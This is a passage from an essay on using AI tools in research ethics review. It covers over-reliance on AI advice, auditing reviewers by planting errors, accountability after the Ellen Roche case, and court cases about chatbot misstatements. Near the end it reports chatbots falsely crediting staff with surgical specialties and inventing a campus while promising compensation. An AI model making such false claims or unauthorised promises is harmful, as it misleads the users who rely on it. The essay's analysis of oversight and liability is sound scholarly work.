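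The comparison of the two policies is weaker evidence about the effects of AI use, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. A committee that bans AI summaries, or allows them only after a member has read the file, should expect similar rule-breaking.

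These trials offer ethics committees some reassurance, since AI assistance did not visibly distort thousands of decisions. But the trials measured averages, and the average score would barely change if AI made some reviewers too lenient and others too harsh. None of the three trials tested an AI that recommends an outcome, which some tools used by committees would do.

Conference review and ethics review also have different human safeguards. Several people review a conference paper separately before anyone discusses it, and a more senior researcher weighs their reports. An expedited ethics review may have only one reviewer, and even a full board is a weaker safeguard if every member starts from the same AI report. If each of ten members independently had a 30% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the same AI report misled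 all ten in the same way, that chance would stay close to 30%.

Reviewers also miss problems when they work without AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Keeping AI out of an ethics committee's work would prevent over-reliance, but the committee would still miss some problems.

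### Should the AI or the committee go first?

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want committee members to start much of their work from the AI's preliminary review, which includes a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. They accept that members could defer too much to the AI. To guard against this, they propose testing the tool before use, training members, and auditing how often and why reviewers depart from its recommendations.

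Hosseini and colleagues write that a human in the loop "does not always guarantee quality or safety". They cite AI-assisted papers that journals retracted even though authors, editors, reviewers and copyeditors had all handled them. They think human oversight fails especially when people lack the training or incentives to check. They prefer that committee members finish their own review before any AI check, and that the check use only a validated tool that the institution hosts.

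The retracted papers show that human checks can fail, but not how often, or whether the same people would have done better without AI. The two groups differ less than they seem to, since both reserve the final decision for people. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also have the AI compare the board's proposed decision with past ones, after members have reviewed the study. The groups disagree mainly about whether members should see an AI's assessment of the study before forming their own.

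*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 US clinicians and a customised GPT-4, tested whether clinicians do better using AI before or after forming their own answer. The AI-first group could use the AI from the start of each diagnostic case. The AI-second group answered alone, then saw the AI's view and a comparison of the two, and could revise. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians' answers before they saw any AI output. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 percentage points.

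This counts against any general rule that people should judge first. But the AI alone scored about as well as either group or better (the paper gives 90% in one place and 87% in another), so the clinicians lost little by following it. Nobody has shown that an AI is better than an ethics committee at judging whether risks are reasonable. If the committee is better, its members have more reason to judge first than these clinicians did, because their independent views are worth protecting.

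The audits that Porsdam Mann and colleagues rely on also have a problem. If members read the tool's recommendation before deciding, they may agree with it only out of deference. This would also undermine the plan to retrain the model on differences between its output and the final decision, because deference produces no differences to learn from. An audit needs at least a sample of cases in which members committed to a decision before reading the recommendation.

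Hosseini and colleagues' default is therefore better for judgements about risk, consent and fairness, although they support it more with argument than with trials. The order matters much less for clerical checks. If a tool reports that a consent form is missing, staff can look for it in seconds.

### Which remedies are likely to work?

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice only partly prevents over-reliance. The physicians in the CORA experiment all recorded an answer before they saw the advice, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. The more dependable benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record, which lets a committee see who changed their mind and in which direction.

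The tool should also assess the application without access to the members' views. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A second opinion that echoes the first would give a committee false confidence. The simplest solution is to generate the AI's report from the application alone and withhold it until the members have written down their provisional decisions.

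Requiring members to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice gives up much of the time that committees hope to save, since every member still has to read the file. A committee under pressure will be tempted to treat the provisional decision as a formality. A member who types "approve, no concerns" after two minutes meets the requirement without having considered the file carefully.

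Members might be less likely to over-rely on AI advice if they had to record why they accepted or rejected each important piece of it, and point to the relevant part of the application. The rule would need to cover acceptance as well as rejection, because agreeing becomes the easier choice if only disagreement requires a written reason. None of the experiments here tested this requirement. Members could also give stock phrases as reasons or have a chatbot write them, so someone would have to read a sample.

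Monitoring how often members overturn the tool's advice is easy, and a rate near zero is a good reason to investigate. Like an agreement rate, though, the overturn rate alone can't show whether members are checking. In the formula's terms, it equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*. Suppose one office has a tool that errs 10% of the time, and its members catch 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct advice. They would overturn 4.8% of the tool's recommendations. In a second office, the tool errs about 3.2% of the time, and members catch 90% of the errors and wrongly overturn the same 2% of correct advice. They would also overturn 4.8%, but the final error rate would be 2.3%, compared with 8.8% in the first office.

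The office can separate the two by planting errors, which measures *c* directly. It takes past or invented applications, alters the tool's report on some of them, and counts how often members notice. It should add false statements to some reports and delete correct warnings from others, since the deletions test for omission errors. Members should know that such tests happen but not which files are tests, and no test file should lead to a real determination.

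The tests would also give members feedback that their ordinary work lacks. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback could help them learn when to trust the tool. However, measuring how well members catch errors takes many tests. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the range to about 60% to 78%, but a small office might need years to run that many tests. Committees that use the same tool would therefore do better to pool their results.

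## Who is accountable when a researcher follows AI advice?

A researcher who follows AI advice is still accountable for her proposal, and the committee is still accountable for its determination. The main codes and regulations on human research don't let either of them transfer that duty to a tool. But AI advice can make the duty harder to carry out well, and it involves companies and developers who influence the outcome but have no obligations to the committee.

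### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Suppose a tool fails to flag the danger of a leak, the nurses' survey answers get out, and one nurse loses her job. Asking who is "responsible" could mean any of four things:

- Cause: whose act or omission contributed to the harm?
- Blame: who knew about the risk, or should have known, and could reasonably have acted differently?
- Accountability: who must explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences?
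- Liability: whom can a court or regulator order to pay compensation or a penalty?

The answers can differ. The tool's omission may be one cause of the harm, but it makes no sense to blame software or to demand that it justify itself. A university may owe the nurse an explanation for a mistake that none of its senior staff could have prevented. A researcher who knowingly ignores a danger is to blame even if nobody gets hurt. Who is liable depends on contract, negligence and product liability law, and claims against whoever supplied wrong advice face additional difficulties.

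### The death of Ellen Roche

The closest precedent, the death of Ellen Roche, predates AI tools. Roche was a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician at Johns Hopkins who volunteered for a study of how normal lungs keep the airways open. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a blood-pressure drug from the 1950s that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved for inhalation. She died about a month later. Hosseini and colleagues date her death to 1998, but it happened in 2001. Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's magazine that autumn, gives the date as 2 June, and OHRP (2001) sent Hopkins its findings on 19 July.

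OHRP found that the researchers and the IRB had both failed to obtain published evidence linking the drug to lung damage, which routine database searches and recent textbooks would have revealed. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* gives a slightly more favorable account, in which the search covered the medical database PubMed and one current textbook and found no cause for concern, although other databases and older textbooks did raise concerns. The difference affects blame, which depends on what a careful researcher would have found, but it matters less for accountability, because the researchers and the board had to explain the omission either way.

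The literature search was one failure among several. The first volunteer to inhale the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers didn't report this promptly, and they gave the drug to others before the symptoms had cleared. The rules required the board to discuss the study at a full meeting, but it never did. It also approved a consent form that called the drug a "medication" and didn't mention possible lung damage.

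Some board members had asked good questions in writing, but nobody sent them to the researcher. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of an FDA inspection in September 2001, lists their questions about the drug's regulatory status, the choice of dose and the animal studies. The same questions from an AI tool would have made no difference unless someone had passed them on.

The researcher and the board had also relied on each other. Hopkins officials told OHRP that the board had trusted the information it received because it knew the researcher was experienced. The researcher's lawyer told the FDA that his client had looked to the board for guidance on whether he needed the agency's permission. Both had wrongly believed he didn't need it, partly because the study tested basic physiology rather than a treatment, according to *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded*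 (2001).

Responsibility for Roche's death was assigned without a full explanation of its cause. Hopkins had concluded that taking part in the study most likely killed her, but its medical dean, Edward Miller, told PBS that "we don't truly understand the mechanism of her death". By then OHRP had suspended nearly all federally funded human research at the university. The order affected about 2,400 studies, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, and most of them must have been unrelated to hexamethonium. OHRP let most of the research resume three days later. Hopkins took full responsibility for the death as an institution, while its internal investigation blamed both the lead researcher and the board.

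### What the researcher owes

The oldest of these duties comes from the Nuremberg Code, part of the 1947 judgment that convicted Nazi doctors of crimes including experiments on prisoners. Under the Code, which OHRP reproduces on its website, everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" must ascertain the quality of the participants' consent, a personal duty that "may not be delegated to another with impunity". A researcher may still ask a tool to simplify a consent form, but if the tool rates the form as clear and the nurses misunderstand it, the researcher can't use the rating as a defence.

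The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires that responsibility for protecting participants always rest with physicians or other researchers, and never with the participants themselves, even if they have consented.

Neither document is a statute, but US regulations impose similar duties. The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) bars an investigator from involving people in research without legally effective consent, unless a waiver or exemption applies. In drug trials, FDA regulation 21 CFR 312.60 makes the investigator responsible for following the study plan and protecting participants' rights, safety and welfare. The FDA enforces these duties against individuals. In a notice to one researcher, FDA (2005) treated a signature on the standard investigator's form as agreement to take them on, and began proceedings that could have barred the researcher from receiving experimental drugs.

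The international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), takes the same approach. The current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) sets the old and new definitions of an investigator side by side and shows that the new one expressly includes responsibility for the trial's participants. Investigators may delegate tasks but keep the ultimate responsibility. If the sponsor hires a service provider to support them, the investigators make the final decision on whether that provider is appropriate, according to the Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*. Although the guideline was not written with proposal-checking tools in mind, the principle carries over easily, and researchers who can refuse such a tool are accountable for accepting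 it.

The FDA regulation and the ICH guideline would apply to the researcher studying nurses only if she tested the sleeping drug. The Common Rule would cover both that test and her survey.

AI advice leaves these duties in place but may change what counts as reasonable care. Universities already expect researchers to check what a tool gives them. Northeastern University holds researchers accountable for what they submit "regardless of how that material was generated", and tells anyone without the expertise to evaluate risk to find someone who has it. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* makes principal investigators responsible for verifying all AI-generated content. Researchers could eventually be expected to use AI tools as well. If a cheap tool reliably found old toxicity reports, a researcher who didn't use it might look careless.

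Research misconduct is a narrower charge than carelessness. NIH (2026) warns that researchers may commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI in ways that depart from accepted practice, for example by presenting invented references as real. The National Science Foundation's definition covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism whether a person commits them directly or through "other persons, entities, or tools", so a researcher can't escape the charge by blaming the software. But missing a risk because a tool missed it is none of those offences. Most of the failures that endanger participants would therefore fall outside misconduct rules.

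### What the committee and the institution owe

The board itself must make the risk findings that the Common Rule requires. OHRP held the Hopkins board to this duty even though the researcher had given it incomplete information, because the board had not asked for more. By the same reasoning, a board can't base its findings on a clean report that the researcher attaches to her application.

If the board uses its own tool, it must still be able to explain its decision. If it says only that the software flagged a proposal, the researcher has no specific objection to answer, and the minutes record a poor reason for the decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who favour such tools, acknowledge that people may see even partly delegating moral judgements as abdicating responsibility.

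The institution promises the government that it will follow the rules, and it must give its review boards enough staff and written procedures to do so. At Johns Hopkins, the Office for Human Research Protections found no minutes for 18 of the last 21 meetings of one group of boards, and concluded that the university needed more boards and staff. A university with the same problem today might buy an AI tool instead, which could help with the backlog, but the university would be accountable for choosing it.

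An institution that offers researchers a tool also takes on some responsibility for it, because they will reasonably assume that somebody has checked it. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, want institutions to tell researchers how reliable different models are, how to use them responsibly, and "what to do in case something goes wrong". Few researchers could test a tool's reliability themselves, so it makes sense for the institution to do it.

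### What the developer and the model provider owe

The research codes and regulations discussed above assign no duties to the developer of a researcher-side tool or to the company that supplies its model. Their legal duties, if any, come from general law and from what they promise their customers.

Developers and model providers still control things that nobody else does. The developer writes the prompt, chooses the wording of the report and decides whether to publish test results. A developer who knows that a tool often misses older literature, and doesn't tell users, is to blame for some of the consequences. The model provider is less involved. Anthropic supplies the model behind EthicAlly but has no reason to know about any particular proposal. However, a provider can replace or retire a model, and a tool that worked well might then work differently with the same prompt. The provider should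 at least notify developers of such changes, and the developer should test the tool again.

Grohmann warns that if an AI system's mistake seriously harmed participants, it could be unclear who was ultimately responsible. EthicAlly is unusual because Grohmann both developed it and heads the committee at the institution that hosts it, whereas at most universities the committee will not know the developer. If Grohmann's committee reviewed a proposal that EthicAlly had helped to shape, Grohmann would be accountable for the advice and for part of the review.

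### The tool and the committee both miss a risk

Suppose the researcher plans to test the sleeping drug and asks a tool to search for evidence of side effects. The tool misses some old reports that the drug can cause liver damage. She submits its summary, the board approves the trial, and a nurse becomes seriously ill.

This resembles what happened to Roche, except that the tool did the search instead of the researcher. The researcher must explain why she relied on the search. Whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew about its coverage and whether a routine second search would have found the reports. The board must explain why it judged the risks reasonable, and it is more open to blame if it asked for nothing beyond her summary.

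A researcher and a review board can each be fully accountable for failing to do the same check, and neither is less accountable because the other also failed. OHRP criticised the Hopkins researchers and the board in the same finding for missing the same literature, and did not divide the fault between them.

Thomas Harter, the bioethicist and IRB chair who noticed AI-written protocols, told Kusterbeck that investigators stop worrying about a study's ethics because they expect the IRB to catch errors, while the IRB relies on the investigator to make sure the science is sound. An AI tool gives both another reason to be less careful, because the researcher may assume that the tool has searched the literature properly, and the board may assume that the researcher has checked the result.

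### The tool answers "exempt" and the researcher begins

Now suppose the researcher wants to survey the nurses and keep their names. She asks a tool whether the study needs review, it answers "exempt", and she starts sending out questionnaires the same day. The tool was wrong, because this version of the survey needs a limited review.

The researcher is accountable here even if participants' answers never leak. The board is not, because it never saw the study. At a university that reserves exemption decisions for its own staff, she would have broken the rules even if the tool had been right. Her accountability would be less clear at a university that lets researchers use an approved online form to decide whether a study is exempt. If she entered accurate information and the form gave the wrong answer, the university would be mainly accountable.

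Even an exemption from a real board doesn't protect a study if the board was wrong. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* describes the Keystone study of infection control in intensive care units, which an IRB at Johns Hopkins had determined was exempt. After an anonymous complaint, OHRP decided that the board was wrong, and the study had to stop collecting follow-up data. The Keystone researchers could at least show that they had asked the right people, but the nurses' researcher would face the same interruption without that defence.

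Regulators also treat starting early as a violation in itself. FDA (2024) sent a warning letter to a researcher over two drug studies that began enrolling people 11.5 and 10.5 months before the researcher submitted the required application. Ten people had enrolled, and seven had received a study drug. The researcher attributed this to a failure to tell the clinical investigator to submit new studies to the FDA first. The case concerned a missing drug application, not a missing ethics review, but a researcher who started early because an AI tool said they could would probably have no better excuse.

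The developer could have made this mistake less likely by having the tool display "This study may qualify for exemption, so ask your IRB office before you start." That wording would have been just as helpful and harder to mistake for a determination.

### The researcher ignores a correct warning

In another version, the tool warns that nurses could lose their jobs if their answers leak, and it recommends storing their names separately from their answers. The researcher assumes this is boilerplate and doesn't change the plan. The board doesn't notice the problem either, and the answers leak.

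The researcher is more to blame than if the tool had missed the risk, because she had read about it in the tool's report. The saved report would show this to anyone who investigated. The developer did what a user could fairly expect.

Still, a researcher can fail to act on a correct warning without being careless. Chatbots gave long lists of concerns about the Sephora Kids proposal, which the university's IRB had approved as exempt. A researcher who has seen several such lists may reasonably stop treating each item as urgent. Whether she was careless depends on whether she considered the correct warning and had a reason to reject it. A note written at the time, such as "names are already on a separate server", would show that she did, even if she turned out to be wrong.

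A researcher who avoids the tool so as not to see its warnings can't claim that the risk was unforeseeable, because researchers can also be blamed for what they should have known. OHRP, for example, faulted the Hopkins researchers for missing literature they had never read. If institutions judged researchers only by what was on file, not running the tool would be safer because it would leave no record of a warning, and careful researchers would have a reason to avoid checking.

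Hosseini and colleagues suggest that applicants who disclose their use of AI could upload the tool's output with the application. In this case, the board would have received the warning and might have prevented the leak. If it hadn't, it would have had to explain why it too had ignored the warning.

### The advice is sound and the committee rejects the proposal

Even if the tool correctly identifies spoken consent as the safest option for the study of undocumented migrants, the committee could insist on signatures and reject the proposal. The researcher would then lose four months and perhaps her funding.

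Nobody may be to blame for the rejection, since competent committees disagree about consent. The committee is accountable for its reasons, which the Common Rule would require it to give in writing. The researcher can use the tool's arguments in her reply, but they gain no weight from having come from a tool. The developer owes her nothing for the rejection unless it promised approval. If the university supplied the tool, the IRB office should explain why the tool recommended something its board won't accept, and correct the tool's instructions.

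Delay can also do harm. Joel Seah, one of the Chat-IRB researchers, told Kusterbeck that it can hold back useful knowledge and push investigators to rush their studies. But accountability for such harm is weak. OHRP could investigate Hopkins because a volunteer had died, whereas the migrants who might have benefited from a study that never took place are unlikely to complain, and the Common Rule seems to make nobody responsible for inquiring on their behalf.

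Researchers can also cause their own delays. Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* warns that AI-written applications often describe different procedures in different places, which leads to more comments and possibly more rounds of revision. A researcher who submits an inconsistent application can't reasonably blame the committee for the lost time.

### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

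The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. A learning machine develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its user can fully predict, so nobody meets this condition for some of its actions. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

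Part of Matthias's argument fits the sleeping-drug trial, because nobody at the developer or the model provider could have foreseen that the tool would miss those particular reports. But a researcher read the tool's summary and submitted it, and a board approved the trial, so at least two people had the chance to know more and act differently. The argument has more force when a tool's output determines the outcome without anyone considering it.

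One criticism is that responsibility doesn't require foreseeing each specific error. A researcher who knows that a tool makes mistakes, and relies on it without checking, can foresee in general terms the risk she is taking. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding people responsible includes practices besides blame, such as asking them to answer for what happened or to change how they work. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also separate blame from accountability, but conclude that AI can create gaps in both.

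Separating blame from the duty to explain seems right for ethics review. If the researcher and the board had both searched carefully, and the liver reports were almost impossible to find, nobody would deserve blame for the nurse's illness, but both would still have to explain what they did. The same can be true when nobody uses AI. If nobody could have found the warnings about hexamethonium, Roche's death would have been a blameless accident, and Hopkins would still have owed her family an explanation.

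A second idea, the problem of many hands, fits the Roche case better. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He proposed judging each person by what they contributed and could have done, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, extended the problem to software, which is usually built by many people and often by several companies.

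At Hopkins, responsibility was shared among the researchers, the board members whose questions were never sent, whoever should have sent them, and the officials who had given the boards too few staff. AI tools add the developer and the model provider, which makes accountability harder in practice. OHRP could visit Hopkins, interview 21 board members, read the files of more than 60 studies and suspend the university's research. But it exercises its authority through institutions that have agreed to follow the rules, so it has no obvious way to make a software company explain a prompt. An institution can partly fix this by contract, for example by requiring a supplier to keep records and help with investigations, but a researcher who uses a public chatbot has no such contract.

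In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, even when that person had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

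University policies that make researchers accountable for everything a tool produces could have this effect. But a pilot may have only a few minutes to understand a failing system, while the nurses' researcher has weeks to check the advice, can ask colleagues, and can usually choose not to use the tool. She had full control over both starting a study based on the word "exempt" and ignoring the warning about names, so it is fair to hold her accountable in those cases.

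Elish's argument applies better to people with less choice. A student whose department requires a particular tool can't be expected to know that it misses older literature. A junior member of the IRB office who must clear fifty AI-screened files a day can't be expected to read them all properly. If an institution disciplined either of them without changing the tool or the workload, it would be doing what Elish describes. Whoever imposes a tool or a workload on someone should answer for the errors that person had no realistic chance of catching.

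### Does disclosing AI use settle the matter?

Some committees now ask applicants whether they used AI. Harter's IRB has added the question to its application form, and he wants researchers either to rewrite an AI-written protocol or to state where they used AI. Regis College wants researchers to disclose AI contributions and requires the investigator and adviser to sign a pledge to follow its policy. Resnik and colleagues recommend that clinical researchers disclose their use of language models and take full responsibility for what they submit.

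Hosseini and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that recommendation, argue that disclosing AI use doesn't solve the responsibility problem for applications to ethics committees. They consider disclosure sufficient for a journal article because its authors are ultimately responsible for the content. But they argue that an application is meant to reflect the research team's own ethical planning, its understanding of the moral issues and its plans to reduce risk. A researcher who delegates the writing may understand those issues and plans less well.

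Ohio University asks researchers how and where they will obtain consent, who will obtain it, and how they will prevent coercion. Some AI-generated answers explained why these things are important but never described the plan. A reviewer can spot that omission, but would find it harder to notice that a researcher had never thought about the fluent, specific plan she submitted. If a tool wrote the procedure for helping distressed nurses, the researcher might not know what to do when one of them phoned her in tears, and the board wouldn't learn this from a note that "AI assisted with this section".

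The contrast with journal articles is less sharp than Hosseini and colleagues make it. Authors are supposed to understand their papers, and applicants are also ultimately responsible for their applications. The important difference is that an application describes what the researcher will do to people. She has to carry out the plan, often in situations it didn't cover.

An obvious objection is that committees have long accepted applications that researchers didn't plan or write entirely by themselves. Grohmann's institution offers researchers human advisers on ethical design. Regis College and Ohio University have consent templates, and Regis requires researchers to use its own. If a researcher may copy a paragraph on confidentiality from a template, or adopt a consultant's plan for recruitment, it isn't clear why getting the same text or plan from an AI tool should be worse.

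Hosseini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that institutions already rely on checklists and ready-made toolkits whose users may not understand the reasoning behind them. They reply that AI could make the problem worse by separating researchers and reviewers further from ethical reasoning. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how much worse. Templates can cause problems too. OHRP found that the standard consent wording at Hopkins was hard to understand and included material irrelevant to some studies, and it had already told the university once to add missing elements.

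A template and a consultant have safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The institution has read the template and can correct it for everyone at once. A consultant has a name and a reputation, and can be called to explain the advice. An AI tool writes new text each time, so the researcher may paste in text that nobody has read. This is a reason to check AI text more carefully, but it doesn't show that the researcher understands her study less than one who used a consultant.

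If a board is worried that a researcher doesn't understand her plan, it can question her about it. Someone from the IRB office could ask what she will do if a nurse becomes distressed, and who will be able to connect names with answers. Her replies would help show whether she understands the plan, regardless of whether she, a consultant or a chatbot wrote it. This would take too long for every survey, but it seems feasible for studies with more than minimal risk.

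Disclosure is still useful, because if a tool turns out to miss a whole class of risks, the office can find the other applications that relied on it. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at a US medical research institute, told Kusterbeck that what matters is how and to what extent AI influenced the design of the research. A form that asks which tool the researcher used, for which sections and how she checked the output would therefore be more useful than a yes-or-no box. It would also raise expectations of the board. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether disclosure creates new duties for reviewers, but a board that knows a tool wrote the section on drug risks will find it hard to justify checking nothing.

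## Can a researcher hold anyone to advice that was wrong?

Suppose a university's tool tells the researcher surveying nurses that her survey is exempt. She sends out the questionnaires, and a week later the IRB office tells her that the survey needed a limited review. She could ask the university to honour the tool's answer, to pay for the work she has lost, or at least not to punish her. She probably can't make it honour the answer, and compensation would depend on facts that are hard to prove. Her strongest case is for avoiding punishment.

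The closest precedents concern airline fares, disability benefits and tax. None comes from research ethics, so they apply only by analogy.

### Compensation for a chatbot's mistake

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

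The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so it was reasonable to rely on the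 chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt interest, fees and C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Within days, the law scholar Hedley (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also gave the tribunal very little evidence, so a better-prepared defendant might have done better.

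The nurses' researcher would have a harder case than Moffatt. The tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, but a university that offers its employee a tool is not selling her anything. As a professional, she also probably knows about the IRB office and could have asked it. Her reliance on the tool would look more reasonable if it were on the IRB office's web page and the page had no notice to wait for confirmation.

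Her loss may also be smaller than it seems. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position a customer would have been in without the false statement. If the tool had answered correctly, the researcher would have applied for a limited review and waited for the result, so she can't blame the tool for that wait. She could claim only for what she wasted by starting early, such as staff time and any answers she had to discard. Similarly, if a tool reports that a proposal is ready and the committee rejects it, the committee would have rejected it anyway, unless a correct warning would have led her to fix the problem first.

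### Whose statement is it?

A German court has since examined in more detail whether a chatbot's answers count as statements by the company that uses it. In April 2025, a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the rest of the website had never claimed they were. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims.

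Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on the website's accurate text. The court held that the answers were still the company's own conduct because the company set the chatbot's operating limits. After the complaint, the company stopped the false claims by changing the chatbot's instructions and adding a keyword filter, and the court took this as proof that the company controlled the chatbot.

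Many universities would find it hard to distinguish their own tools from Aesthetify's. At Appalachian State, for example, staff can edit the proofreading tool's prompts on a web page. But the Hamm case was about stopping a misleading commercial practice, and the association did not have to prove that any patient had lost money. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

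No similar US case appeared to have been decided by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Under a California statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other side was partly at fault. A Californian university therefore couldn't blame its tool, but it could argue that the researcher should have checked with the IRB office.

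Several other recent cases involve people whom an AI described falsely. Bastian (2026) reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content after they wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected the argument that users should check the results themselves. Google plans to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). In July 2026, Google failed to have a US defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck ended early (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). These cases are a poor guide to the researcher's claim because she could have checked the advice before she followed it, whereas the publishers could not protect themselves by checking a summary that other people read.

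A Chinese case more closely resembles that of a researcher using a public chatbot. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang showed it evidence to the contrary, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The news site Sixth Tone reported that the court held that an AI can't make a legally binding promise and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Liang also needed to prove fault and concrete damage, according to the CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

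The Canadian and Chinese results can be reconciled because Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, while the chatbot Liang used described a university that had no connection to the chatbot's developer. A university tool that explains the university's own exemption policy is more like Air Canada's chatbot, whereas a public chatbot that guesses at the same policy, or writes "I guarantee approval", is more like the one in Hangzhou.

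### Can wrong advice bind the authority that gave it?

Even if the university had to compensate the researcher, that would not mean her survey was exempt. The main U.S. precedent on this point is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990).

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Under the old rules, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his former job's current pay for two years in a row. In 1982, Congress reduced this to a single year. In 1986, Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist told him the old rule and gave him an out-of-date official form that confirmed it. Richmond worked the overtime, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

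He invoked estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution lets the government pay out money only as a statute authorises. If wrong advice could create a right to payment, officials could in effect rewrite the law by misinforming people. The Court left open whether estoppel could succeed against the government in a case that did not involve public money. According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, an archived guide for government lawyers, the Supreme Court has never held that it can.

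*Richmond* does not settle the researcher's case, because most IRBs don't belong to the federal government and she wants an exemption, not money from the Treasury. Justice White's separate opinion is more useful here. He saw "a world of difference" between stopping the government from using a discretionary power and making it violate a statute. By analogy, she has a much better chance if she asks the university not to discipline her, which is within its discretion, than if she asks it to overlook the missing limited review, which is like asking it to break the rules.

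Honouring wrong ethics advice could also harm people who took no part in the exchange between the researcher and the tool. This reason for refusing didn't arise in either Moffatt's case or Richmond's. Air Canada paid for its own chatbot's mistake, but if a committee had to honour a wrong "exempt", the nurses' answers would have less protection than the rules require.

The Court also argued against liability on practical grounds, saying it might produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice". It predicted that agencies would offer less information and that people who couldn't afford private advisers would suffer most. The prediction had no evidence behind it, but it is plausible for ethics tools too. A university that had to pay for every mistake might withdraw its tool, which would matter most to researchers with no experienced colleague to ask.

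The Court pointed out that legislators can protect people who rely on bad advice. Under a 1989 law, someone who failed to apply for certain Social Security benefits because of official misinformation could count as having applied on the date they received the misinformation. A university could do something similar without weakening its review, by giving the researcher the place in the queue she would have had if the tool had told her to apply.

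### What users of government tools may rely on

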